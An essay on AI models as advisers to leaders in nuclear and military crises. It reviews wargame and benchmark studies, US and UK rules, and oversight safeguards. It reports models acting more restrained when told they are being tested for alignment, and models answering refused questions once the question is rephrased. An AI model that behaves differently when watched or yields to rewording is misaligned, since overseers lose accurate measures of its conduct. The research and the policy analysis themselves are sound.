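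The models' forecasts matter more than their moves to a leader who wants an analyst. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12. It judged that GPT-5.2's resolve might be cracking, because GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat and not followed through. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 habitually failed to carry out its threats and predicted a conventional mobilisation, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. Both forecasts were too reassuring. A president who reads that a rival is bluffing may push harder, so an assessment can contribute to escalation by understating a danger as well as by exaggerating it.

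Payne also had each model play itself once. The Claude game reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended on turn 7, while the GPT-5.2 game ran for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Single games in different scenarios are weak evidence, but they suggest that the effect of rivals sharing a model depends heavily on which model they share.

### Models as advisers

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing how a leader would actually use AI. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, they wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to recommend what a given state should do. The same team had built the earlier foreign-policy benchmark in which country names changed the advice. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. The researchers asked every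 question five times and shuffled the options each time.

Each of the eight models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up 8% of answers from ERNIE and 23% from GLM, both Chinese models.

A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A minister who asked one of those questions once would see a single confident recommendation, with no sign that the next answer might contradict it. Asking again would expose the inconsistency, but a consistent model is not necessarily cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent of the eight models, also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

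The advice also depended on the state. On average, the models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because nuclear doctrines differ and some states do threaten early use. The benchmark has no correct answers and no human comparison, so it cannot show whether 8% is too low or 23% too high. Its most useful result is the disagreement between runs, because a recommendation that changes for no reason is a poor basis for a decision, whatever the right answer is.

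Even this benchmark measures only the model's answer, not how a leader responds to it. Rivera and colleagues considered AI advisers safer than AI systems that can act alone, but warned that people might come to carry out the advice with little thought, so that the model would in effect make the decisions. The experiments on automation bias make that worry reasonable, but nobody seems to have tested it with senior officials in a simulated nuclear crisis.

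### How much the wording matters

Adding a few words to a model's instructions can make it more warlike, but may also make it less so. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the calm-world version of Rivera's game with a small model from the French company Mistral. They chose a model with little safety training so that it would be harder to restrain. In some runs, they lowered its "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. In others, they added fewer than 50 words to the instructions.

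| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to balance goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The de-escalation instruction also eliminated nuclear attacks, which were already rare. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested only one model, with ten runs per setting, and did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their aims.

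These methods also suit a model acting as a player better than one acting as an analyst. A minister who asks whether an army will mobilise needs an accurate probability, and telling the model to think about de-escalation may just make its answer more reassuring. Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more consistent, whether they are right or wrong. If an aide can halve a model's aggression with one sentence, an aide with different aims can presumably increase it.

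In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight recent models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over Greenland. Escalatory moves, such as military posturing and economic pressure, made up 10.7% of actions under a neutral prompt and 28.6% when the prompt presented an American takeover as a real possibility. All eight models became more escalatory under the second prompt.

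A prompt that stressed international law and self-determination produced 10.9%, which Adl and Williams interpret as law counteracting coercion. But in their design, the legal prompt is a separate condition from the one that mixed law and coercion, so the result may mean only that legal language changed little by itself.

The data also have a serious flaw. About a third of the 3,615 game files came from a mock program that stood in for the models. The main figures use only the English-language games, but about 12% of those were also mock runs. Judging by the number of observations, they were left in the analysis. The coercive prompt probably still had a large effect, but its exact size is doubtful.

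Models may also behave differently when told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 current models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" reduced it to 7.3, and the score fell for every model. The chance of success had the largest influence on the answers of 17 models without the added sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 with it. A government that openly tests a model for restraint may therefore approve one that is less restrained when a minister later consults it.

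The language of a question can change a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? (2026)* gave nine models the final move in a confrontation between a nuclear power and a state without nuclear weapons, changing only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. A model that refuses a minister's question may therefore answer it when an aide rephrases it.

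### People escalate too

Without human players for comparison, a high rate of escalation may only mean that the scenario is dangerous. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) presented 48 teams, made up of 214 national security experts, with a simulated crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and had three OpenAI models simulate similar teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine, so the more advanced models resembled the experts less.

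Some of the models were more willing than the experts to use a new AI weapon for targeting, but all three also chose more often to hold fire unless fired upon. It made no significant difference whether the simulated players were "pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths", which is more worrying for anyone who wants a model to imitate a cabinet. The simulated discussions also kept up what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", whereas someone in a real meeting might object.

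In the exercises run by Solopova and colleagues, the students and all six models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, with the students somewhere in the middle. This supports the view that crises push players to escalate, whether they are humans or models. But the models agreed with the students on 25% to 54% of choices in the first round and only 16% to 33% in the second, so a model that resembles human players at the start of a crisis may not do so a few moves later. Students are also an imperfect stand-in for ministers, since neither they nor the models had anything to lose.

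The simulations give good reason not to rely on a model for restraint, but they do not show that models are more warlike than the people who would otherwise decide.

### Could better analysis calm a crisis?

An accurate system could also persuade a frightened leader to wait. If he believes that an attack is 90% likely when the evidence supports 60%, the system's assessment could bring his estimate below the threshold at which he would act. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite another of Jervis's arguments, that people tend to see the actions of others as more coordinated and intentional than they are. A system could correct that tendency by quickly finding the ordinary explanation for a troop movement, such as an annual exercise.

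Fast, independent evidence has calmed a crisis before. In November 1979, data from a training exercise made American warning computers show a large Soviet missile attack. Officers compared the display with satellite and radar reports, which showed no missiles, and recognised the false alarm within minutes. AI could make checks this fast possible for questions that now take analysts days. In the boarding example, a check is worth making if the loss from delay is less than 0.6. A system that compared the manifest with the intercepts in a minute might bring that loss close to zero.

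The argument is sound, but it depends on conditions that a crisis makes harder to meet. The calming assessment has to be right, and the models that Li and colleagues tested on the Iran war at first predicted quick containment. The leader has to believe the assessment, though a sycophantic system might feed the leader's fear instead. The rival has to calm down too, and a private assessment in one capital does not reassure the other, so leaders would still need to talk, perhaps over a crisis hotline. There is no public case of an AI assessment calming a real crisis, although governments would have little reason to publicise one.

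The Carnegie exercise suggests that AI might also help by slowing decisions down. When the organisers offered the experts an imaginary AI assistant that proposed military options and explained their likely consequences, the experts immediately asked how it worked and why it recommended what it did. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the human specialists in the room before trusting it. Chivvis and Kavanagh see a risk that the United States would lose the initiative through such delays, but also a chance to consider more options and question assumptions.

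This was an expert discussion of a hypothetical system, and it produced no measurements. The participants were also inclined to ask how a system works, which a president alone with a chatbot may not do.

A group can also stop questioning the AI's assessments. One expert compared having an AI system at a national security meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and junior officials might hesitate to contradict either. Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that a group with too much confidence in the system could converge on its view, leaving the AI effectively running the meeting even with a human in the loop.

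The agencies with the most money will probably build the best AI systems, and those systems are likely to reflect their builders' assumptions. If the defence department has the most capable model, a president choosing between a blockade and a negotiation may hear the military's view twice, from a general and from an AI system that appears independent.

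## What rules apply to these systems now?

Few published rules would stop a president from hearing the same view twice in this way. American intelligence agencies must apply their usual standards to analysis that AI helps them write, and they must usually tell the reader AI was involved. But in June 2026 the White House rescinded the American rule that dealt most directly with machine-written intelligence. Most of the remaining rules concern weapons or agency staff, and almost none apply to a leader who consults a chatbot himself.

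### Directive 203 and machine-written analysis

Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for US intelligence agencies, dates from 2015, before chatbots could draft usable text. It applies to the agencies' analytic products, with no exception for text written by software. McMahon (2024), writing for Harvard's Belfer Center, called for an update to clarify who owns analysis that AI helped produce.

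ODNI answered that question five months later in a separate directive, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It makes intelligence staff responsible for any analysis they derive with AI, and directs agencies to design their AI so that staff can meet Directive 203. An analyst who signs a model's page on the mobilisation therefore has the same duties as if she had written it herself.

It is less clear which rules apply if a president questions an agency's system directly. Directive 505 holds intelligence staff accountable, but the president may get an answer that none of them has seen. A chatbot's reply may also not count as an analytic product, in which case Directive 203 would not apply.

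Directive 505 also requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. NGA does this with "machine-generated" labels. Agencies may leave out the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods. They must also audit their AI systems periodically, list their models in a central registry, and keep outputs traceable to inputs as far as practicable.

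The directive does not specify what the accountable person must check. The Cipher Brief's *Before the IC Trusts AI* argues that agencies should define what a human reviewer must verify and which decisions they can never fully delegate to AI. Without such a list, an analyst could read a model's draft only for style, approve it and believe she had reviewed it.

Directive 505 also has large exemptions. Only its section on risk management applies to free public AI that an agency has not modified and that its staff use lawfully and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who asks a free chatbot about the mobilisation may therefore not have to notify readers, even though a colleague who uses the agency's own system must do so.

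A standard on citing sources, which ODNI signed in December 2024, may close part of this gap. Federal News Network reported that it covers public and commercial information, including AI services. According to MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data, AI Services Guidelines*, it explains how officers should cite AI-generated reports and generative AI systems in finished analysis.

The false report about the Chinese ship shows that the duty to notify readers of AI use can depend on who wrote the report. A notice might have revealed the chatbot's part earlier, but Directive 505 applies to the agencies that the law lists as members of the intelligence community. Special Operations Command, where the analyst worked, is not on that list, so the duty may not have applied unless the military had adopted a similar one.

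### Guidance on foundation models

In November 2024, ODNI issued interim guidance on foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. According to *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026), the guidance was the first to apply two older sets of rules to these models: Executive Order 12333, which governs American intelligence activities, and the attorney general's guidelines under that order.

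The guidance covers how agencies acquire and modify models, what staff put into prompts and how they use the outputs. An agency "acquires" a model when it hosts or accesses it differently from the public, according to the summary *Interim Guidance on Foundation AI models issued by the Intelligence Community*. AGORA's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* lists the main requirements as lawful acquisition, safeguards for information about Americans and regular privacy reviews.

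Feldman thinks rules designed for databases are a poor fit for models, which encode patterns from their training data. This is a serious problem for privacy, but the guidance does little to ensure accuracy either way. An agency could acquire a model lawfully, protect every American's data and still tell a commander that a harmless ship was carrying nuclear parts.

### The framework that Trump rescinded

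In October 2024 the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and a companion framework for managing AI's risks. According to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, the framework prohibited agencies from issuing intelligence analysis "based solely on AI outputs without sufficient warnings". It also barred them from removing human involvement in steps critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Because it included "informing", the rule covered what the president learns before giving a launch order as well as the order itself.

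The framework is almost certainly no longer in force, although the intelligence agencies' web page *SI Ethics* still lists it, with "AI" changed to "SI" for "super intelligence". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but Directive 505 describes the framework as NSM-25's companion document.

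The rescission also weakened Directive 505. The directive's risk-management section, the one part that applies even to free chatbots, took its minimum practices and restrictions from NSM-25 and the framework. ODNI may have added its own restrictions that still apply. The rest of the directive probably still applies, since the new memorandum does not mention it and the Trump administration had earlier amended it rather than revoking it. A statute also requires the director to maintain some policy on AI, as PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* sets out, and a presidential memorandum cannot repeal a statute.

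The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) that NSM-25 had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The privacy group EPIC replied in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum gives agencies little information on how to protect people's rights. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) nevertheless sees the memorandum and an executive order on AI security as a turn toward greater caution.

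Klare has a point about security and control. The memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system that missions depend on unless the government knows and approves. If agencies enforce this, a supplier could no longer quietly replace the model that a leader consults. But no published rule seems to have replaced the requirement for a warning on machine-written analysis, and the critics are right that this is a loss.

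The memorandum also forbids agencies from using AI to "embed ideological bias", but does not define the term. An official could cite this rule to stop an aide from slanting a model's instructions, or to make the model more favourable to the president by calling unwelcome answers biased.

A new policy on governing AI in national security systems was due by 3 September 2026, along with a classified annex. No public version of the policy seems to exist.

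### The missing assurance standard

Assurance means evidence, usually from testing, that a system will work as its users need. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an intelligence community standard on AI assurance under Directive 505. ODNI does not seem to have published one. In March 2026 it was still developing a framework and standards to speed up adoption of AI for cybersecurity and other tools, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). It is unclear whether that work included the assurance standard.

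The June memorandum then ordered a joint strategy for risk management and assurance, as well as standard testing methods, by 3 October. Agencies had to submit these for White House review before publication, so both may exist without being public. The strategy has to set baseline security practices, which would help against tampering but would not ensure that a system is well calibrated.

A good standard would be hard to write. Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, know of no test that can guarantee that a model will behave as intended. Tests can reveal that a model is unreliable, but passing them does not prove that it is reliable. The paper is mainly about models that deliberately deceive their users, but the same limit applies to honest mistakes.

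### The Pentagon's case for speed

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, which Hegseth issued in January 2026, aims to remove bureaucratic barriers. It set up a board that can waive internal requirements but not legal ones, and called for the newest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release. The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, the possibility that a model may not always do what its users intend.

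Its defenders warn about falling behind competitors, as does the June memorandum, which claims that those competitors use AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. The forecasting results give this warning some support. The best bots trailed Metaculus's professionals badly in mid-2025 but had almost caught up a year later. A rule that delayed new systems by a year could therefore have left commanders with much worse forecasts.

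That is a good reason to avoid long delays, but a weak reason to skip labels and records, which take little time. Frequent replacement also makes it harder to learn how far to trust a model. If each version stays in use for 90 days and a typical forecast takes 60 days to settle, only forecasts from the first 30 days will settle before the next version arrives. Staff will therefore finish measuring a model's calibration just as they stop using it.

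Another complaint is that units use different tools under different rules. Directive 505 allows this even within a single agency. It exempts AI that a department supplies to its intelligence agencies if they do not use it for intelligence and it does not run on intelligence networks. The directive does not apply when an NGA officer uses GenAI.mil to draft a travel policy, but it does apply if she asks the same chatbot to assess a foreign army.

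The Pentagon's best-known rule on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons. It requires them to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions without explicitly limiting where they can use AI in reaching those decisions. Gary Corn, a former military lawyer, told him that an inquiry into a mistaken strike would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and any AI behind it. That review comes after the strike and gives a commander little help in deciding what to check beforehand.

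The June memorandum ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 by 3 September. Congress has also focused on weapons. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but would not ban its use in nuclear targeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### Britain and the European Union

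Britain also regulates the people who write assessments. PHIA requires them to keep a referenced copy of each product. This rule should also apply when a machine writes the draft, because it covers the finished product. PHIA does not seem to have published an equivalent of the American duty to tell readers about the use of AI. Under the government's general AI guidance, civil servants should keep meaningful human control over AI at the right stages. Such guidance is hard to apply to a minister's private questions to a chatbot, because the minister is the human in control.

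The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious general law on AI, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service's own analytic system would normally be exempt. The Act does cover public chatbots, but it does not require a prime minister who asks one about a foreign army to have the answer checked.

### Agreements between states

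In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of verification, and it does not cover the information on which a leader bases that decision. A leader who ordered a nuclear strike because of a false AI warning would still have complied with the statement, because a human made the decision.

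The AI incident line that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 could help after something has gone wrong. If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship, Washington could have used such a line to explain that the intelligence was false. But American officials would have needed to know this themselves, and they discovered the chatbot's role only by re-examining the report. A government that does not record where its claims came from may have no useful information to share over the line.

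The other side also has to answer and believe the caller. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government might blame AI for a deliberate act, and its rival could not easily check.

In December 2026, the head of MI6 called for AI crisis hotlines. A hotline between Washington and Beijing does not give London its own, and a false assessment could just as easily start a crisis between other states.

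### The leader who asks for himself

The American rules apply very differently depending on who asks about the mobilisation and which system they use.

| Who asks, and how | Does Directive 505 make someone accountable for the analysis? | Does it require telling the reader about AI? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA analyst, on the agency's system | Yes | Yes, with exceptions for secrecy and operations |
| CIA analyst, on a free public chatbot | Probably not, though Directive 203 still applies to the finished product | Probably not, though the citation standard may |
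| Special Operations Command analyst, on a military system | Probably not | Probably not |
| White House aide, on a public chatbot | No | No |
| President, on an intelligence agency's system | Unclear | He already knows |
| President, on a public chatbot | No | He already knows |

AI use by a White House aide is the hardest to notice. White House staff are not an intelligence agency, so an aide can paste a chatbot's answer into a memo without violating Directive 505. The president may never learn where the answer came from.

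The rules do not bind the president, partly because his own administration writes them. The June memorandum contains orders to his subordinates, and the director of national intelligence, who issues Directives 203 and 505, works for him. He can change these rules or ask someone outside the agencies.

Congress has more independence, but it has found presidential advice difficult to regulate. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires many outside advisory groups to keep records and hold open meetings. In 1989 the Supreme Court read the act narrowly, partly to avoid deciding whether the law interfered with the president's constitutional powers. The act also covers only committees and similar groups, so it would not normally apply to a chatbot.

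Public records laws come closest to covering leaders' own conversations with AI systems, but they led to the release of only seven of Peter Kyle's prompts in Britain and none of Karsten Wildberger's in Germany.

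## How could a direct AI channel be checked?

A government can let an AI assessment reach its leader at once but forbid the use of force based on it until a person has checked the evidence. This would keep most of the speed of a direct channel and guard against its most dangerous mistakes. Other safeguards can make that check easier or help investigators find out later what went wrong. Most of the evidence for them comes from human institutions, because no government seems to have published a test in which a leader consults AI. The leader would have to accept these safeguards, or a legislature would have to impose them.

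### Labels on each claim

Labels on individual claims would help the reader see which sentences to doubt, which a general notice that AI helped write the report doesn't do. In a report on the foreign army, "reservists have received call-up papers" might link to an agent's message, and "trains are moving towards the border" to two satellite photographs. "The army will attack next week" would carry a mark showing that the model inferred it and that no source states it. A guess would then be much harder to mistake for a reported fact, even on an official-looking page.

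The software that retrieves the documents should generate the labels, because the model may misreport where a claim came from. The Cipher Brief's essay on life after the intelligence cycle proposes storing each item with its source, the step by which the system found it, and the decisions of every analyst who handled it. The writers build such systems, so they have a stake in the idea, but they also warn that a model's explanation of its own reasoning is not a reliable record of why it reached a conclusion.

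Even a genuine link may not support the sentence it is attached to. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang tested four AI search engines in 2023 and found that about a quarter of the citations did not support their sentences. Newer systems are probably better, but someone still has to open the links to check that they support the text.

Labels also take up a busy reader's attention. CETaS warns that details about a tool can lead decision-makers to give it more weight and disregard other sources. Most people in its study thought a finished assessment usually needed only a statement that AI had contributed. That is enough if a model translated a newspaper, but too little if the whole conclusion depends on the model's inference. A reasonable compromise is to label on the page only claims that would change the conclusion if they were false, and put the other labels behind links.

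An aide can defeat the system by retyping the text into a memo without the labels. Readers should therefore treat an unlabelled claim as unchecked. An agency could also mark everything "AI-assisted" to protect itself, and readers would soon stop noticing the label.

### A person's check before any use of force

Before an operation begins, an officer who had no part in the report would identify the claims the operation depends on and read the original evidence for each. The officer would also look for evidence that the model did not supply, and could delay the operation until that evidence was found. The commander would still get the warning immediately and could follow a ship or raise an alert in the meantime.

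This safeguard protects against acting on a false claim, the most harmful mistake a direct channel can cause. The officials in CETaS's tabletop exercise considered AI findings useful for starting an investigation and deciding where to look next, but not sufficient on their own for high-stakes action. CETaS expects officials to demand less assurance as they get used to AI, which is a reason to put the safeguard in writing before they do.

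The strike on the school in Minab shows why the officer needs fresh evidence. According to CNN's sources, the outdated information behind the strike's coordinates came from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Military Times reports that a central question in the inquiries was whether a person had verified the target. An officer who checked the coordinates against the same outdated database would have approved them, but might not have after seeing a recent photograph.

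The check takes time and trained staff. If a command handles 1,000 targets a day and each check takes half an hour, the checks take 500 hours a day and require about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. A large military can assign that many people, though it would have to train them first. Half an hour is far too long if missiles may already be in the air, so a government has to arrange separate satellite and radar checks for that case in advance.

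Commanders could evade the rule by calling every operation urgent. One remedy is to require any commander who waives the check to sign a statement explaining why, which an inspector then reviews. A tired officer might ask the same chatbot whether its report is correct, so the rule should require the officer to read the original documents.

### Delivery to the agencies at the same moment

In 2002, White House staff heard the Pentagon's criticism of the CIA without hearing the CIA's answer. This would be harder if the system sent each assessment to the leader and to the agencies that cover the subject at the same time. The agencies would have perhaps two hours to attach an objection of up to one paragraph, but they could not edit the assessment or hold it back. If an agency stayed silent, the leader would see "no reply", so that nobody mistook silence for agreement.

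The technology for a direct channel has existed since at least 2007. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) describes an electronic system, built by Israel's military intelligence directorate, Aman, that sent analysis and raw material to Israeli decision-makers almost in real time and let them communicate directly with analysts. Kuperwasser, a former senior intelligence officer, counts it as a success because it made intelligence more accessible and more desirable to leaders, but that doesn't show whether their decisions improved. He also argues that intelligence officers must keep some distance from leaders to stay objective.

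Simultaneous delivery would also stop a middle-ranking officer from withholding or delaying a warning. In the autumn of 2023, a sergeant in Israeli signals intelligence, known publicly as "V", warned that Hamas had practised a large attack from Gaza. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) quotes a lieutenant colonel's reply: "It sounds imaginary to me." The Jerusalem Post reports that another officer failed to pass some of V's warnings to the head of Aman, or passed them on late and in vague terms. Hamas attacked on 7 October, though V had not predicted when an attack would come.

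A former head of Israel's "Devil's Advocate" unit, which challenges Aman's assessments, draws a different lesson in The Cipher Brief's review of the failures a year later. He argues that strategic warning must rest on all available sources rather than on selected raw reports. According to the article, isolated reports about Gaza could not convince readers that they needed to act. Both lessons can be right. V's warning should have gone to leaders at once, and analysts should have added context while the leaders were reading it.

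Objections are useful only if agencies object to wrong assessments more often than to correct ones. Suppose that 10% of the system's assessments are wrong, and that agencies object to 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the correct ones. An assessment then has a 31% chance of being wrong if agencies object to it, and about a 3% chance if they don't. But if nervous agencies object to 80% of the correct assessments too, an objection gives the leader no information. Somebody should therefore track how often each agency's objections turn out to be right.

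This design also exposes the leader's questions to many more people. A prime minister who asks what would happen if he abandoned an ally would not want the question to leak. He might switch to a private chatbot, which would defeat the safeguard. Agencies could instead receive an assessment only when he shares it or relies on it for a decision, but he would then decide when they see one.

### Do official dissenters work?

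In 1974 Aman created the review department that became known as the Devil's Advocate unit. An inquiry had recommended it after Israel failed to foresee Egypt's attack of October 1973, according to Al Majalla's *How Israel misread Hamas*. The department has challenged Aman's assessments for half a century, so it is one of the best available tests of whether a government can institutionalise dissent.

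INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* reviews a 2023 history of the department by three writers with access to Aman's internal documents. They describe friction with analysts who took criticism personally, and assessments worded so loosely that critics struggled to find an argument to challenge. The department is too small to read everything a large intelligence organisation produces. It has been most effective when the head of Aman trusted the head of the department. Similar efforts in Israel's other two intelligence agencies, Mossad and Shin Bet, had little success.

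The writers judge the department more by whether it encouraged competition between interpretations than by whether its critics were right. Encouraging competition is a sensible purpose, but this standard makes failure hard to recognise. Aman also gave the writers a prize, so they may have been kinder to the department than an outsider would have been.

The hardest test of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit came before the Hamas attack in 2023. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, citing Israel's Channel 12, reports that the unit's head gave four warnings in the three weeks before the attack. He argued at two intelligence meetings, and in notes to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, whereas most officials believed it wanted quiet. His account comes from a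 letter he wrote after the attack, when he had every reason to emphasise his warnings, but investigators can check the dated notes.

If his account is accurate, the critic did his job and his readers ignored him. Hanauer and Connell write that Aman neglected structured methods, which left dissenters outside any formal analytic process. A government could respond by requiring the leader or a named deputy to record why he rejected a written objection before acting against it. The reply might be only one boilerplate sentence, but it would at least show that somebody had read the objection.

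Experiments, mostly with students, modestly support the use of devil's advocates. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found that groups using a devil's advocate on a business problem made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. But members of the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to work together again. Charles Schwenk's 1990 analysis of many such experiments also found devil's advocacy more effective than relying on an expert's advice alone.

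Real disagreement seems to work better than assigned disagreement. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared assigned devil's advocates with people who truly held a minority view. The true dissenters stimulated more original thinking. In an experiment about a personal injury case, people who faced an assigned devil's advocate tended to think of more reasons for the view they already held.

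Governments can also turn a real dissenter into an assigned one. George Ball, a senior State Department official under Lyndon Johnson, opposed escalation in Vietnam. James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy in the same administration, wrote in 1968 that Ball's colleagues had made him their in-house devil's advocate, which let them listen to him politely and feel that they had considered the other side.

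In 1972, the political scientist Alexander George proposed an alternative called multiple advocacy. The president hears several advisers who believe in different policies, and a neutral official, usually the national security adviser, makes sure that every serious option has a capable defender. George thought this would work only if the president took part, there was enough time to argue, and the advocates had comparable expertise, influence and debating skill. AI could help a small office match the research of a large department. But a machine that the president regards as his own would have far more influence than the other advocates, and there may not be time to argue in a crisis.

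### A second model that looks for faults

Some people in CETaS's study suggested using one AI system to attack another's output. The second system could read every source behind an assessment in minutes, which Aman's small department never could. It could catch a misread document, an ignored explanation or a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. This check costs little compared with a team of analysts, but every false objection takes up somebody's time.

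Nemeth's research suggests a problem with telling a second model to find faults in the first model's answer. The second model becomes an assigned devil's advocate, so a leader can easily dismiss its objections as ones it was told to make. A better approach would be to give the second model the question and the original documents before it sees the first model's answer. If it then puts the chance of mobilisation at 30% and the first model put it at 80%, the disagreement didn't come from an instruction to object. An official can then ask the second model to explain the gap and look for faults in the first model's answer.

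Some evidence shows that debate between models helps people find the truth. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models argue for opposite answers to questions about stories the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The software marked which quotations really came from the story, which again shows the value of provenance. But each story was complete and contained its answer, whereas in a crisis the evidence may be forged or a key fact may be missing.

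The Pentagon has several suppliers to choose from. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) lists companies that will deploy their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Some others on the list, such as Amazon Web Services, also host other developers' models, so a buyer should check that two suppliers do not provide the same model. Kim and colleagues found that even models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

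A leader's staff could defeat this safeguard by choosing a weak critic or passing on only its mildest objections. The system should therefore deliver the critic's full answer with the assessment.

### Published scores

A leader who knows that the claims a system rates as 90% likely come true only 70% of the time can allow for its overconfidence. To measure this, an office outside his staff would store each assessment as soon as the system produced it and score it once the outcome was known. The Cipher Brief's essay proposes the same for human analysts. It says nobody may revise a stored judgement, because people would otherwise soften it in hindsight. It acknowledges that scoring does not make anyone more accurate, although it can help trace an error to a particular source or assumption.

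A useful score needs a fairly large number of claims. Suppose a system's claims come true 80% of the time when it rates them 90% likely. Over 64 settled claims, chance would typically move the observed share by about 5 percentage points, so the 10-point gap would start to stand out. Over 16 claims, chance would typically move the share by 10 points, which could easily hide the gap.

Scores are also easy to manipulate. If 70 of 100 claims came true, an office that dropped ten of the false ones as "too unclear to settle" could report 70 out of 90, or 78%. It could also add easy questions, such as whether Norway will have a coup. To prevent this, the office should set the rules for settling a claim before the outcome is known and publish how many claims it dropped.

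Some scores would have to stay secret, because a foreign government could learn from them which of its activities the system understands. Publishing only totals for broad subjects would reduce this risk but would hide a weakness limited to one country, so legislators with security clearance should see the details.

### Logs that inspectors can open

A log records the question, the documents the system retrieved, the version of the model, its instructions and its answer. An investigator can use the log to find out whether the model, an analyst or a bad source caused a mistake, though it will seldom stop the mistake in time. People may also take more care if they know somebody could read the log. After CNN reported the incident with the Chinese ship, three senators asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access, according to IANS.

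Officials have defeated weaker checks by keeping the records themselves. In 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general investigated Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to discuss military strikes. Hegseth would not hand over his phone or give an interview. The investigators had to rely on screenshots *The Atlantic* published and a few messages he provided, according to the news site NOTUS. They could not establish how often he had used Signal for official business.

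An automatic log on a server outside the leader's office would be harder to withhold. Each entry could include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that if anyone deleted or changed an entry, the codes would no longer match. If the office gave the latest code to a court or legislature every day, anyone who recalculated the codes to hide a change could be caught by comparing them with those copies.

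Inspectors can also lose their independence. In November 2025 the House Oversight Democrats (2025) wrote to Hegseth about his overhaul of the inspector general's office, quoting experts who called the overhaul part of "a coordinated assault on oversight". The Democrats are his political opponents, but they point to a real weakness, since an inspector may depend on the official under investigation. Giving a few legislators from each party their own access would help.

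The main drawback of a log is the loss of candour. A president who expects his opponents to read his questions may ask fewer of them, or ask a private chatbot instead. A fair compromise might give inspectors access at once and legislators access after a delay, except when an assessment has contributed to the use of force. Foreign spies would also badly want the log, because it would show what worries the president.

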